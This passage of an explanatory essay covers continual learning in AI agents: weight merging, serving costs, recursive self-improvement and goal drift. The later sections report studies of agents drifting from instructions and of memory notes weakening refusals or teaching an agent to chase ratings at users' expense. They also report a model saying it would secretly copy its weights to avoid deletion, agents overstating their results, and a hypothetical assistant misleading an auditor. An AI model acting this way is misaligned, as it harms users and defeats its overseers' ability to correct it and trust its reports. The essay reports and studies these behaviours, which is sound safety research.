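Here *A* and *b* are constants for a given model size, with *b* small. Merging six specialists gave more than 90% of the improvement from merging all nine. Larger models had lower errors and needed fewer specialists to come close to the floor. Merging also nearly matched the results of training one model on all the fields together, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

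This is encouraging for a handful of specialists, but averaging is a poor way to preserve rare lessons. If only one of a thousand copies learned something, averaging shrinks its change to a thousandth of the original size, whereas a change that all of them made keeps its full strength. More elaborate methods trim or rescale the changes first, but with eight or more specialists, they differed from plain averaging by only about 2%. Adding more copies therefore brings the model closer to the floor, which depends on what the changes have in common. The specialists had also trained on large sets of prepared solutions, which are much cleaner than a year of office work.

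### Serving a different model to every firm

A developer could avoid merging by letting each firm keep its own changed weights, but running so many versions is expensive. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and then calculate with them. If many conversations use the same weights, the chip can fetch them once and process the conversations together. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, explained the economics on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

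The study cards for the interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, include a calculation of how many conversations a chip needs to be fully busy. The time for calculating should equal the time for fetching:

*B* × *N*_active / *C* = *N*_total / *M*

*B* is the number of conversations, *N*_active is the number of weights that take part in producing one token, and *N*_total is the number of all the weights. *C* is the chip's calculating speed and *M* is the speed at which it reads memory. On modern chips, *C* is about 300 times *M*. For the DeepSeek V3 model, the cards assume that an eighth of the weights take part at a time, so

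*B* = 300 × 8 = 2,400

At about 20 milliseconds per token, 2,400 simultaneous conversations produce about ten billion tokens a day. That is more than the importer of machine parts needs, though a very large company might need that many. When the chip serves a single conversation, it fetches only the active weights, but in the time this takes it could do the calculations for about 300 tokens. This fits Patel's estimate that serving a single user with separate weights would be at least 100 times less compute-efficient.

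Adapters avoid most of the penalty, because all users still share the main weights. Patel's estimate applies if what a firm teaches the model doesn't fit into an adapter. In the consolidation experiments, small adapters were bad at exact details, so a small firm would probably get a common model with notes and perhaps an adapter. The cost of separate weights gives developers a strong reason to pool lessons in the common model. Patel assumes that every copy will learn its own job as fully as a person would, and the cost also makes that less likely.

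### Does the millionth copy learn anything new?

Patel himself doubts that the gains would continue at the same rate. In *Thoughts on AI progress*, he writes that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth perhaps nothing the others hadn't already learned. He suggests that improvement might follow a power law in the number of copies.

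If the system's error rate halved with every tenfold increase in copies, a thousand copies would cut errors to an eighth of the single-copy rate, and a million would cut them to a sixty-fourth. The first thousand would remove 87.5% of the original errors, and the other 999,000 only another 11%. That further reduction could still matter a great deal to a hospital or an airline.

A reader objected on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that some jobs have a very long tail of unusual situations. The reader thinks that in AI research, even the billionth copy would come across something important that the others had not. If a problem comes up once in a million working days, a person who works 220 days a year for 40 years has less than a 1% chance of ever meeting it, while a million copies would meet it about once a day.

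This may be the greatest advantage that pooled experience has over a human career. But somebody has to recognise that the event was important, and the lesson has to survive merging. Averaging the copies' weights would almost erase a lesson that only one copy had learned, and ordinary training on pooled records would give it very little influence. Current ways of merging weights are therefore most likely to lose the lessons that justify running a millionth copy. A written note could preserve such a lesson exactly, as long as a later copy found the note when the problem came up again.

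### Would the leading developer pull ahead?

If models learn from their work, the company with the best one could attract the most users, learn the most from them and improve faster than its rivals. Patel predicts in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that this will increase the returns to being ahead. Companies would also have a reason to release models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June, and Patel counts the delay as months of lost experience.

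Customers would also find it harder to switch to another company's model, much as it is hard to replace an employee who has spent months getting to know the firm. The difficulty would depend on where the learning is stored, since a firm could take its notes to another provider but not its adapter or changed weights.

Half a year earlier, in *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel had argued that no company would pull far ahead of the others. He expected the first version of continual learning to be weak, and competitors to work out how it was done and improve on it. Other supposed advantages, such as having more chat users, had done little to reduce competition. The two predictions are compatible if the returns to experience diminish. If errors halve with every tenfold increase in copies, a company with three times as many copies as its rival would make about 28% fewer errors. That would win customers,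 but the rival would still be close behind.

Rivals can also train their models on the leader's answers. Patel cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, and thinks copied data is the reason. A skill learned from private sessions would partly show in the public model's answers, so competitors could copy some of it. Sutskever likewise expected several very powerful AIs to appear at about the same time.

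Cursor offers a little evidence that a smaller company can keep up in its own field. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 rivalled GPT-5.5 at programming, and that its fast mode cost an average of $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. But Cursor attributes the improvement mainly to other training, so its success doesn't show how much an advantage in user data is worth.

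### Every existing job, or work beyond any human?

If everything in Patel's argument worked, the result would be one system that did each existing job as well as an experienced person, a range no human comes close to. The system could also connect fields that few people know together, for example by noticing that a change in shipping insurance affects how a firm should value its stock. Patel calls such a system functionally superintelligent because it could do every job in the economy. Superintelligence in the stronger sense means far exceeding the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, and a system that matches the best accountant, surgeon and physicist in their own fields doesn't yet do that.

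Pooled experience could take a system beyond human experts in some jobs. A diagnostic system that learned from every hospital would encounter more rare diseases than any doctor. A system that learns from results also isn't limited to imitating people, so it can discover methods that no expert has used. Both advantages are greatest when outcomes are clear and there are many new problems to learn from.

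Many jobs lack either room for improvement or feedback that can detect it. Once the bookkeeping assistant reconciles every account correctly, more practice can make it faster but not more correct. If users judge the work, the system has little to learn from once they can no longer tell good work from excellent work. Byrnes argues that a new field requires new concepts, and more sessions in existing jobs don't automatically produce them.

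Greenblatt's 3,300 lifetimes would make a stronger case for ability far beyond any human, since a developer could devote hundreds of them to one subject. But his calculation assumes human-level learning at human cost, a much stronger assumption than that many copies' lessons can be merged. Patel's argument makes a system with expert ability across existing jobs plausible if learning and merging both come to work well. By itself, it doesn't show that the system would be far better than the best people in most of them. Research is the most likely exception, because it never runs out of new problems.

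## Would a persistent agent speed up its own improvement?

Unlike a bookkeeping assistant, an agent that researches AI could use its discoveries on itself. Suppose such an agent spends six months testing ways to train a model on its own notes. It records every experiment, so it avoids repeating failures and gets better at choosing what to try next. Eventually it finds a method that lets a model learn more from each experiment, and the developer applies it to the agent. The agent then learns faster and finds the next improvement sooner. This is a form of recursive self-improvement, and it offers a second route to superintelligence that doesn't need a million copies working in every occupation.

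### Research on learning

Subramani and colleagues point out that developing better ways to update a deployed agent is itself a significant part of AI research. Agents that automated AI research would therefore very likely design their own continual learning, using their experience to improve how they learn from it. Some AI research, such as designing new kinds of network and training them from scratch, is outside this loop.

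An agent's learning can be self-directed or self-designed. In self-directed learning, people fix the update rule, such as one training run every 24 hours, and the agent looks for tasks that will teach it something. Humans learn this way, since they can choose what to practise but can't change how their brains store it. In self-designed learning, the agent also decides when it needs training, builds the practice material and chooses the training settings.

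Early systems automate parts of their own improvement. In Absolute Zero, a model invents the problems it practises on. SICA, a programming agent, edits the code around its model, which raised its score on SWE-Bench from 17% to 53%.

Becoming a better researcher takes more than good records. Subramani and colleagues quote the researcher Neel Nanda's advice to beginners that there is much more to learn from each result than whether the experiment succeeded or failed. An agent can write down a prediction before each experiment and check it afterwards, but getting it to draw the right lesson and apply it in a different project is still an unsolved problem.

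### When would the loop accelerate?

Whether such a loop speeds up depends on how long each round of improvement takes compared with the one before. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the first round takes 6 months and each later round takes 0.7 times as long as the last. The total time for all rounds is

6 + 6 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.7² + … = 6 / (1 − 0.7) = 20 months

If each round instead takes 1.1 times as long as the last, progress slows down, even though the agent keeps improving.

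| Length of each round relative to the last | Time for 5 rounds | Time for 10 rounds | Time for all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17 months | 19 months | 20 months |
| 1.0 | 30 months | 60 months | No limit |
| 1.1 | 37 months | 96 months | No limit |

No real process could fit infinitely many rounds into 20 months. If every round needed at least a month for training and testing, the rounds would stop getting shorter after the sixth, and progress would continue at one round a month, which is still six times the original pace.

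The ratio depends on ideas, computing power and the time that experiments take. Suppose the first round takes three months of thinking and programming and three months of waiting for experiments. An agent that thinks and programs five times as fast finishes the next round in 3.6 months, a ratio of 0.6. Another fivefold speed-up shortens the next round to 3.1 months, a ratio of 0.87. Without faster experiments or more chips to run them on, no round can take less than three months. Good ideas may also become harder to find, so that each round needs more experiments than the last.

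A memory of past experiments could shorten the wait. If a quarter of the experiments repeat old failures, a reliable record would cut three months of experiments to a little over two. But avoiding repeats wouldn't make each round shorter than the last. For that, the agent would have to keep finding new ways to save time, for example by getting better at predicting which experiments will fail.

Anthropic has already run into one such limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that writing much more code needn't make research much faster, though others there disagree.

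Estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five times as fast, while a model from the AI Futures Project suggests about eight. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which Redwood Research interprets as about 40-fold.

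### A model that edits its own weights

The most direct example of a model improving itself dates from November. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights. SEAL writes training material and leaves the changes to an optimiser, but here the model had to calculate the new values with code it wrote itself. A session works like this:

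1. The model receives its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics.
2. It reads its weights and the internal activity behind good and bad answers.
3. It writes a short program that changes some of the weights.
4. It runs the original and the edited version on the same practice problems and compares the results. It can use its own weights in up to 20 such runs.
5. It submits the edit or withdraws it. In the later sessions, the program first checks the edit on reserved problems.

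In one early session, the model noticed that most of its answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its internal activity in finished and unfinished answers and found a direction *u* along which they differed. It then weakened that direction by 5% in two weight matrices of an early layer:

*W*_new = *W* − 0.05 *uu*ᵀ*W*

Here *uu*ᵀ*W* is the part of the matrix's output that points along *u*. On 490 held-out problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

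A later session did much better with a simpler change. The model raised one setting, the time-step bias, by the same amount in all its linear-attention layers, and its accuracy on the 490 problems rose by 6.6 points. Fewer answers ran out of tokens. On one problem, the original model had repeated a sentence 549 times without answering. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from finishing answers that the model could already work out, rather than from learning new mathematics.

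Memory contributed little to this. The model kept notes so that it could continue when a session's text grew beyond 90,000 tokens, but each session started from the original weights, so the eighth didn't build on the successful edit from the second. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy never fell over the eight sessions, but the model withdrew its edit in five of them. The three remaining edits, if they differed in quality, would arrive in rising order one time in six by chance. Fan and colleagues leave it to future work to let an edited model run the next session on itself, which could start a real loop of self-improvement.

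The ability depended strongly on model size. The version with two billion weights made no edit, and those with four and nine billion broke themselves by adding random noise. When the researchers damaged a copy of the largest model so badly that it solved nothing, the undamaged model restored the copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. It correctly identified the damaged matrix but also changed 19 others. Making only the change to the damaged matrix would have restored accuracy to 55%. Larger models may well be better at such work, but we can't tell from a single family of models how far the trend continues.

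### Can agents invent better ways to learn?

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests a harder part of the loop. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, which is the kind of improvement the loop needs. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents' write-ups also overstated their results. An agent that stored such a write-up as a memory would start its next project with false information about what had worked.

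The test measures whether agents can make one discovery, so it doesn't show whether they would get better at it after several projects. The same is true of a study by Kirgis and colleagues, which MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises. Agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Among other weaknesses, the agents were bad at abandoning failing approaches and drifted from their instructions. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that they ignored explicit rules on how long to explore and how often to seek a review. Better memory might help an agent keep to its instructions, but the agent would still have to judge when to give up on an idea.

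A record of past results is more useful where a program can score every idea automatically. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), models proposed training methods, an automated system ran many of them in parallel, and the models used the results to propose new ones. This search found a method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for GRPO, a standard way of training models by trial and error. But beating a standard baseline is easier than matching a recent human advance, and this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from remembering results and how much from trying many ideas.

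Agents have also been slow to learn from experience outside research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models which played ten games of the complex board game Earthborne Rangers, keeping their own notes, showed little sign of learning from their mistakes. Even when Epoch AI gave them a detailed strategy guide, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives and remained well below an expert player. This suggests that the models made poor use of even good notes. The models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are older than the best systems of late 2026. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, newer agents with a history also got started sooner, but made no more progress after their first working solution.

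### How much faster is AI research already?

Agents can speed up research without inventing whole methods. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published result from the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the test was too easy to be informative.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. The estimate doesn't measure how much faster the work went, or separate the effect of memory from that of better models, tools and instructions.

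Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent more. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even the researchers who saw that evidence were very uncertain how to interpret it.

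Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the illustration above, doubling the pace turns a 6-month round into a 3-month one. If every later round also takes half as long as the last, all of them fit within 12 months. But if the pace doubles only once, every later round takes three months and there is no explosion. One measured doubling is consistent with both cases, though it does show that AI can speed up research considerably before agents learn from experience as people do.

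### Which comes first?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt therefore expect much of the causation to run the other way, with automated research producing human-like continual learning. Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, made this argument in a reply to Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He expected AI to match the best human programmers by about early 2028. Faster programming would speed up research on algorithms, and full automation would speed it up further. He expected flexible learning on the job, which might otherwise seem likely to take until 2032, to then arrive later in 2028.

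This requires about four years of ordinary progress in less than one, so research would have to run at more than four times its normal speed. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about half that.

In the same discussion, Greenblatt says full automation of AI research will probably come before AI learns from each example as efficiently as the best humans. Developers can make up for inefficient learning by building many practice tasks, using large amounts of computation where feedback is scarce, and training on far more data than a person ever sees. He also thinks a lack of learning on the job isn't the main obstacle in most useful tasks. In mid-2025, software agents were more often held back by confusion and poor planning.

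On this view, a persistent agent would be more a result of rapid progress in AI research than a cause of it. The agents doing the research would still need some memory, but logs, code and tables of results might be enough. Experiments produce exact records of this kind, so research is easier to continue from notes than many other jobs. But choosing good research questions may be a skill learned through practice, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that some of this learning will need changes to the weights. If they are right, automated research could stall until continual learning improves. Partial automation could still help people improve continual learning, so the two could develop together.

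The evidence from 2026 favours Kokotajlo and Greenblatt so far. Research at Anthropic sped up even though learning in the weights of deployed models was still mostly experimental. But results on open-ended projects were poor, so the last part of the research process may need better learning.

### Daily updates in *AI 2027* and in practice

*AI 2027* pictures continual learning arriving in stages rather than as a single breakthrough. In Kokotajlo's summary, weekly and later daily rounds of training use a growing amount of experience from real work. This crude method starts in early 2027, and better ones replace it around the middle of the year.

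Cursor updates Composer more often, but those updates teach it to suit Cursor's customers. In the scenario, the updated model also does the developer's AI research, so a better model helps produce the next update. Frequent training creates this feedback only if it makes the model a better researcher.

Developers of the leading general models of 2026 instead release new versions every few months, and the products rely on text memory between releases. A company could be secretly updating an internal research model every day, but there is no public evidence of this. Mowshowitz nevertheless puts the overall acceleration several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. If that is right, AI research has sped up sooner than in the scenario, and without the daily learning it describes.

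## Could an agent's goals change as its memory grows?

Continuity may change an agent's goals as well as its abilities. A developer trains a model to be honest, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then tests whether it does. Six months later, the bookkeeping assistant is working from hundreds of notes written after those tests, or from weights that have changed since. If it behaves differently, it may have a new goal, or it may have lost an instruction or formed a new belief.

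### New beliefs, same values

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that new beliefs can change how an agent acts even if its values stay the same. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after finding out that meat comes from killed animals. The child presumably cared about animals already but hadn't connected them with the meat they ate.

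In Herd's AI example, an agent thinks about the word "people", concludes that the word includes some AI systems, and saves that conclusion. The agent still tries to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people, but it now counts those AI systems as people too.

Suppose the bookkeeping assistant has saved such a note when the finance director asks it to delete an old payments agent. In a very simple model, the assistant refuses if

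*p* × *h* > *b*

where *p* is the probability it gives to the deletion harming a person, *h* is how much it cares about such harm, and *b* is the benefit to the firm. Let *h* be 100 and *b* be 2. Before the note, *p* is 0.001, so the expected harm is 0.1 and the assistant deletes the agent. The note raises *p* to 0.1 and the expected harm to 10, so the assistant refuses. If *p* had stayed at 0.001 and *h* had risen to 10,000, the expected harm would also be 10. The director sees the same refusal whether the belief changed or the value did.

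Herd thinks most of what an agent learns will only help it pursue its existing goals. But people remember conclusions because those conclusions affect what they do, so it is hard to block beliefs that change an agent's goals without also blocking useful ones.

*Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* (2026) tested a belief much like the one in Herd's example. Training Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 6,903 invented documents about a 2027 research report led it to accept the report's conclusion that advanced language models are moral persons. The model then answered 50 questions about an AI that had stolen its user's bitcoin because it had to do degrading work without pay. The share of answers that sided with the AI rose from almost nothing to 38%.

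In longer conversations, the trained model's new belief had a large effect when the topic was AI welfare, but hardly any when the model had to notice for itself that the belief was relevant. When another model interviewed it about AI welfare, it called itself a moral person, although the invented report covered only 11 other models. In one conversation it said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion. But when it had to delete a long-running AI system that had expressed a wish to continue existing, it behaved much like the original model. Its behavior also changed little in four other workplace scenarios.

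Putting a summary of the report in the context, without any training, had an even larger effect on the 50 questions. A belief stored in a text note could therefore affect behaviour at least as much as one trained into the weights, though the experiment didn't include the longer conversations with the summary in context.

### Lost instructions, changed beliefs and changed goals

Suppose the assistant pays a large invoice without asking the director, who had told it always to ask first. There are at least three possible explanations:

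| What changed | What happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction is missing | A summary left out the rule about asking | Put the rule back and repeat the task |
| A belief is different | A note wrongly says the director has approved all payments to this supplier | Correct the note and repeat the task |
| A goal is different | The assistant now puts fast payment above the director's wishes | Restore the rule, correct the facts and see whether it still pays |

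The right remedy depends on why the agent's goal changed. Retraining the model to respect the director would be unnecessary if a summary had dropped the rule. If the weights are frozen, a new goal can last from one session to the next only in the agent's saved text, so deleting that text removes the goal. But if training has changed the weights, the goal can survive even when all the saved text is deleted.

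In practice the categories overlap. The note "fast payment matters most here" might record either a belief about what the director wants or a goal the assistant has adopted. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* measured only behaviour, because its author had no definition of goals that distinguished them from behavioural trends.

### Drift over long runs

"Goal drift" is an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. *Technical Report* (2025), by Arike and colleagues, measured it in agents that traded shares in a simulation, with contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents tended to drift further over long runs and when messages pressed them towards a competing goal. The likely cause was pattern-matching, meaning that the agents became more prone to continue patterns in their context as it grew.

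Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. An agent had to maximise profit while messages urged it to buy shares in companies with low emissions instead. They calculated drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) / total budget

An agent's score is the fraction of its budget in the wrong shares, so an agent with 20% in the wrong shares scores 0.2. Over 30 rounds of trading, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, drifted, but all the newer models stayed at or very near 0.

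The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually recognised the right goal but failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a variant with a longer history. The other models in that variant put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones GPT-4o-mini had bought.

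The instruction stayed in the context, and several models could state it correctly, so their behaviour looks more like a habit copied from the record than a new goal. Unclear wording also played a part. When Menon and colleagues specified that the goal covered shares the agent already held, GPT-5-mini went from partial to full recovery.

A model's own record can have a similar effect. In another test, agents pursued profit for 15 rounds before the researchers changed the standing instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch to the new goal.

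These results suggest that a new model that continues from its predecessor's notes, as HunterJay describes, might also continue its predecessor's mistakes. However, the models in this study received the full history, not notes, and the effect varied a lot between the trading simulation and the emergency room simulation.

### How text in the context changes behaviour

Ordinary work can also change a model's opinions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, questioned models, gave them something to discuss or read, and then repeated the questions. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. When Grok 4 read long political texts, 27.2% of its answers shifted, compared with only 10.8% when it researched the topics itself.

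The debates also changed the models' actions. When Geng and colleagues had them choose between tools that implied different positions, both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed about 40% of their choices. These percentages include any changes that were improvements, since a model that changes its answer after hearing a good argument may be doing the right thing. The effect ends with the session unless the model saves its conclusion.

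Notes about harmless work can weaken a model's refusals. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B solve programming problems for three rounds and summarise in notes the strategies that worked. They then asked it to write harmful code. Adding the notes, with no change to the model's weights, lowered the refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 0.6% to 20.6%.

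Notes can also teach an agent to pursue good ratings at someone else's expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in which past records linked an action to success. In one case's records, reassuring patients had earned good ratings, so a medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. On average, seven leading models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, but never did so without the memories. The researchers designed these memories to mislead, so the figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in normal use.

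Another test followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. If the agent had been trying to get good ratings from the start, it may have formed a new belief about refunds without changing its goal.

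### When the job rewards the wrong behaviour

In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), Subramani, Arike and colleagues describe several ways an agent's goals could change. The most straightforward is that the agent's work rewards behaviour its developer would not have trained. A developer can remove training tasks that reward cheating before release, but once the agent learns on the job, its rewards come from whatever the job happens to measure. People respond to such incentives too, and Subramani and colleagues give the example of hourly workers who become less honest about how they spend their time. If the firm judged the bookkeeping assistant by how early it closed each month's accounts, the assistant might learn to hide unexplained differences in a miscellaneous account.

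Cursor's Composer model did this in a mild form when it found ways to avoid penalties.

Subramani and colleagues cite another possible example from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*. A simulated student uses an agent to do maths homework and doesn't want it to look like the work of an AI:

1. The student sends a problem without mentioning the preferred style.
2. The agent answers. If the answer contains typical signs of AI writing, such as bold text, numbered lists or a boxed result, the student asks for a revision.
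3. A second model reads the student's reply and scores the agent's answer as good, bad or neutral. If the reply contains a useful correction, the second model also turns it into a hint.
4. After every 16 samples, a program uses the scores and hints to update the agent's weights.

Wang and colleagues counted the style as learned once the agent's first answer satisfied the student in three sessions in a row. This took an average of 19.2 sessions when the agent served only the student. It took 11.6 when the same model also served a teaching assistant who graded the homework and a teacher who commented on it, so the model was learning both to disguise AI-written homework and to grade it.

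This would still have happened with frozen weights. An agent with the text memory system Mem0 needed 13.4 sessions when it served only the student, fewer than the agent that changed its weights did.

The experiment shows that a user's reactions can quickly teach an agent something its developer might have wanted to exclude, but not that the agent's goals changed. Avoiding bold text is harmless in itself, the agent was doing what its user wanted, and the researchers didn't test whether it became more deceptive in other work. The model was also small, with four billion weights.

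### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

A lesson from one job would be more dangerous if it changed the agent's behaviour everywhere. Researchers have observed this after some kinds of training and call it emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it. Betley's team trained GPT-4o only on examples of insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity.

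Domingues and colleagues count a change as emergent misalignment only if it results from the training, appears on topics outside that training, and isn't just a loss of ability. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and hostility to humans. As a control, they trained models on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. These models showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so training on a narrow topic wasn't enough to cause emergent misalignment.

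How often this happens is less certain. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Goldstein that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in the largest ones. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the misbehaviour was broad but uneven, and that they could partly predict it from a model's internal activity before the narrow training.

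Researchers also disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the training strengthens a badly behaved character that the model had already learned to imitate. Another is that the model infers a harmful intention from the examples and applies it more widely. A third is that the cause lies in the training process itself.

A persistent agent whose weights are trained on its own work could run into the same problem. But the original experiment used only insecure code, while a bookkeeper's records would normally contain only a few bad examples among many good ones.

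Shao and colleagues studied a case closer to ordinary self-improvement, in which models trained themselves on programming tasks they had invented. The models became less safe, even though the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual, unlike the sudden change in the customer-service agent. An agent trained to use a computer also stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing websites. These agents may simply have lost part of their safety training, which would be dangerous even if they had no new goal.

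### Replacing several values with one principle

Subramani and colleagues also expect agents to change their goals by thinking about them. They use Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for the process in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. Utilitarians do something similar when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and conclude that total welfare is what matters.

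Suppose the bookkeeping assistant has instructions to be helpful to the director and honest with the auditor. In March, the director asks it not to mention a disputed invoice to the auditor. The assistant decides that both instructions exist to protect the firm, and saves a new rule: "When duties conflict, do what is best for the firm in the long run." In May, the auditor asks about a bad quarter. Following the new rule, the assistant might give a misleading answer, which the original instruction to be honest would have ruled out.

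Subramani and colleagues describe four things that might lead an agent to reflect on its values. Its aims might conflict. Its developer might encourage it to reflect, as Anthropic's constitution for Claude does. It might face a situation for which nobody has clear preferences. Or its picture of the world might change. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that there is no sharp boundary between one's future self and other people, and inferred that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future but not about theirs.

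The result can be good, as when someone extends moral concern to animals, or terrible, as when someone concludes that killing everyone would be justified because it would end suffering. A persistent agent can save its conclusion, and any copies that share its memory may adopt it too.

This mechanism has been argued for but not yet shown experimentally. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, from the same series, lists experiments that are still needed. In one, researchers would train a model to pursue different goals in different situations, then put it in a situation where the goals conflict and see how it resolves the conflict. The essay also discusses two serious objections. Agents may reflect only on how to achieve their goals and not on the goals themselves, or their training may give them such good motives that reflection changes little. Subramani and colleagues answer the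 first by pointing out that planning often means asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, so an agent will have some practice in questioning goals.

Herd mentions anecdotes, such as chatbots that claim to be self-aware and say they want to survive, and conversations between models that end in plans for a revolution. But Herd calls this evidence noisy, and it doesn't show a model resolving a conflict between its values and then acting on the result for months.

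### Keeping an agent's character stable

Character training, which teaches a model particular values and consistent behavior, might make an agent's goals harder to change. According to *A list of research directions in character training*, Maiya and colleagues published the first open method in 2025. In this method, a stronger model writes answers with a constitution (a written description of the desired character) in its context. The model being trained then learns to prefer such answers without seeing the constitution, much as in context distillation. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* (2026) calls the subject "largely unexplored in the public literature", because most of the work happens inside AI companies.

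Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that better character training will make a model's values hard to override, even with a lot of later training. Tagade, Zhou and Feng provide some support for this: they reported that strengthening a model's identity reduces and reverses emergent misalignment (cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026). But Domingues and colleagues write that current remedies don't remove the misalignment completely, and that some leave it hidden until a particular kind of prompt brings it out. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model additional safety training, its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

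If an agent's weights change every day, the developer could add a small amount of character training each time. Whether this keeps drift under control depends on how the correction works. Suppose each day's work adds one unit of drift, and the character training then removes a tenth of all the drift so far:

drift after today = 0.9 × (drift after yesterday + 1)

Drift then levels off at 9 units. If the training instead removed half a unit a day regardless of the total, drift would reach 60 units after 120 working days and keep growing. No experiment has established which case is closer to reality. Subramani and colleagues suggest adding character training to an update cycle like Cursor's, but the cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe doesn't include any. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) points out that networks can gradually lose their ability to learn, so after many rounds, corrections might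 become less effective or stop working.

Text memories are easier to correct. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, the agents behaved safely without their notes, so deleting the notes would have solved the problem, but everything useful in them would have been lost. Telling the programming agent to treat its notes only as references solved just part of the problem, raising its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. A person can also read the notes and delete the bad ones, but dangerous notes don't always look dangerous. A manager might keep "Customers who get refunds give high ratings" because it is probably true.

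*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* therefore recommends keeping as much of an agent's learning as possible in text that people can read, edit and restore to an earlier version. If the learning is stored in a separate adapter, a developer can also go back to the original weights, but can't easily remove one bad lesson and keep the rest.

Continual learning could also help developers correct an agent. When an agent misbehaves in a new situation, they could train it on that case straight away, which might work better than adding a line to its instructions. Cursor did something similar when it changed Composer's reward. But developers have to notice the problem first, and Subramani and colleagues warn that methods that work well for teaching an agent new skills may not work as well for correcting its values.

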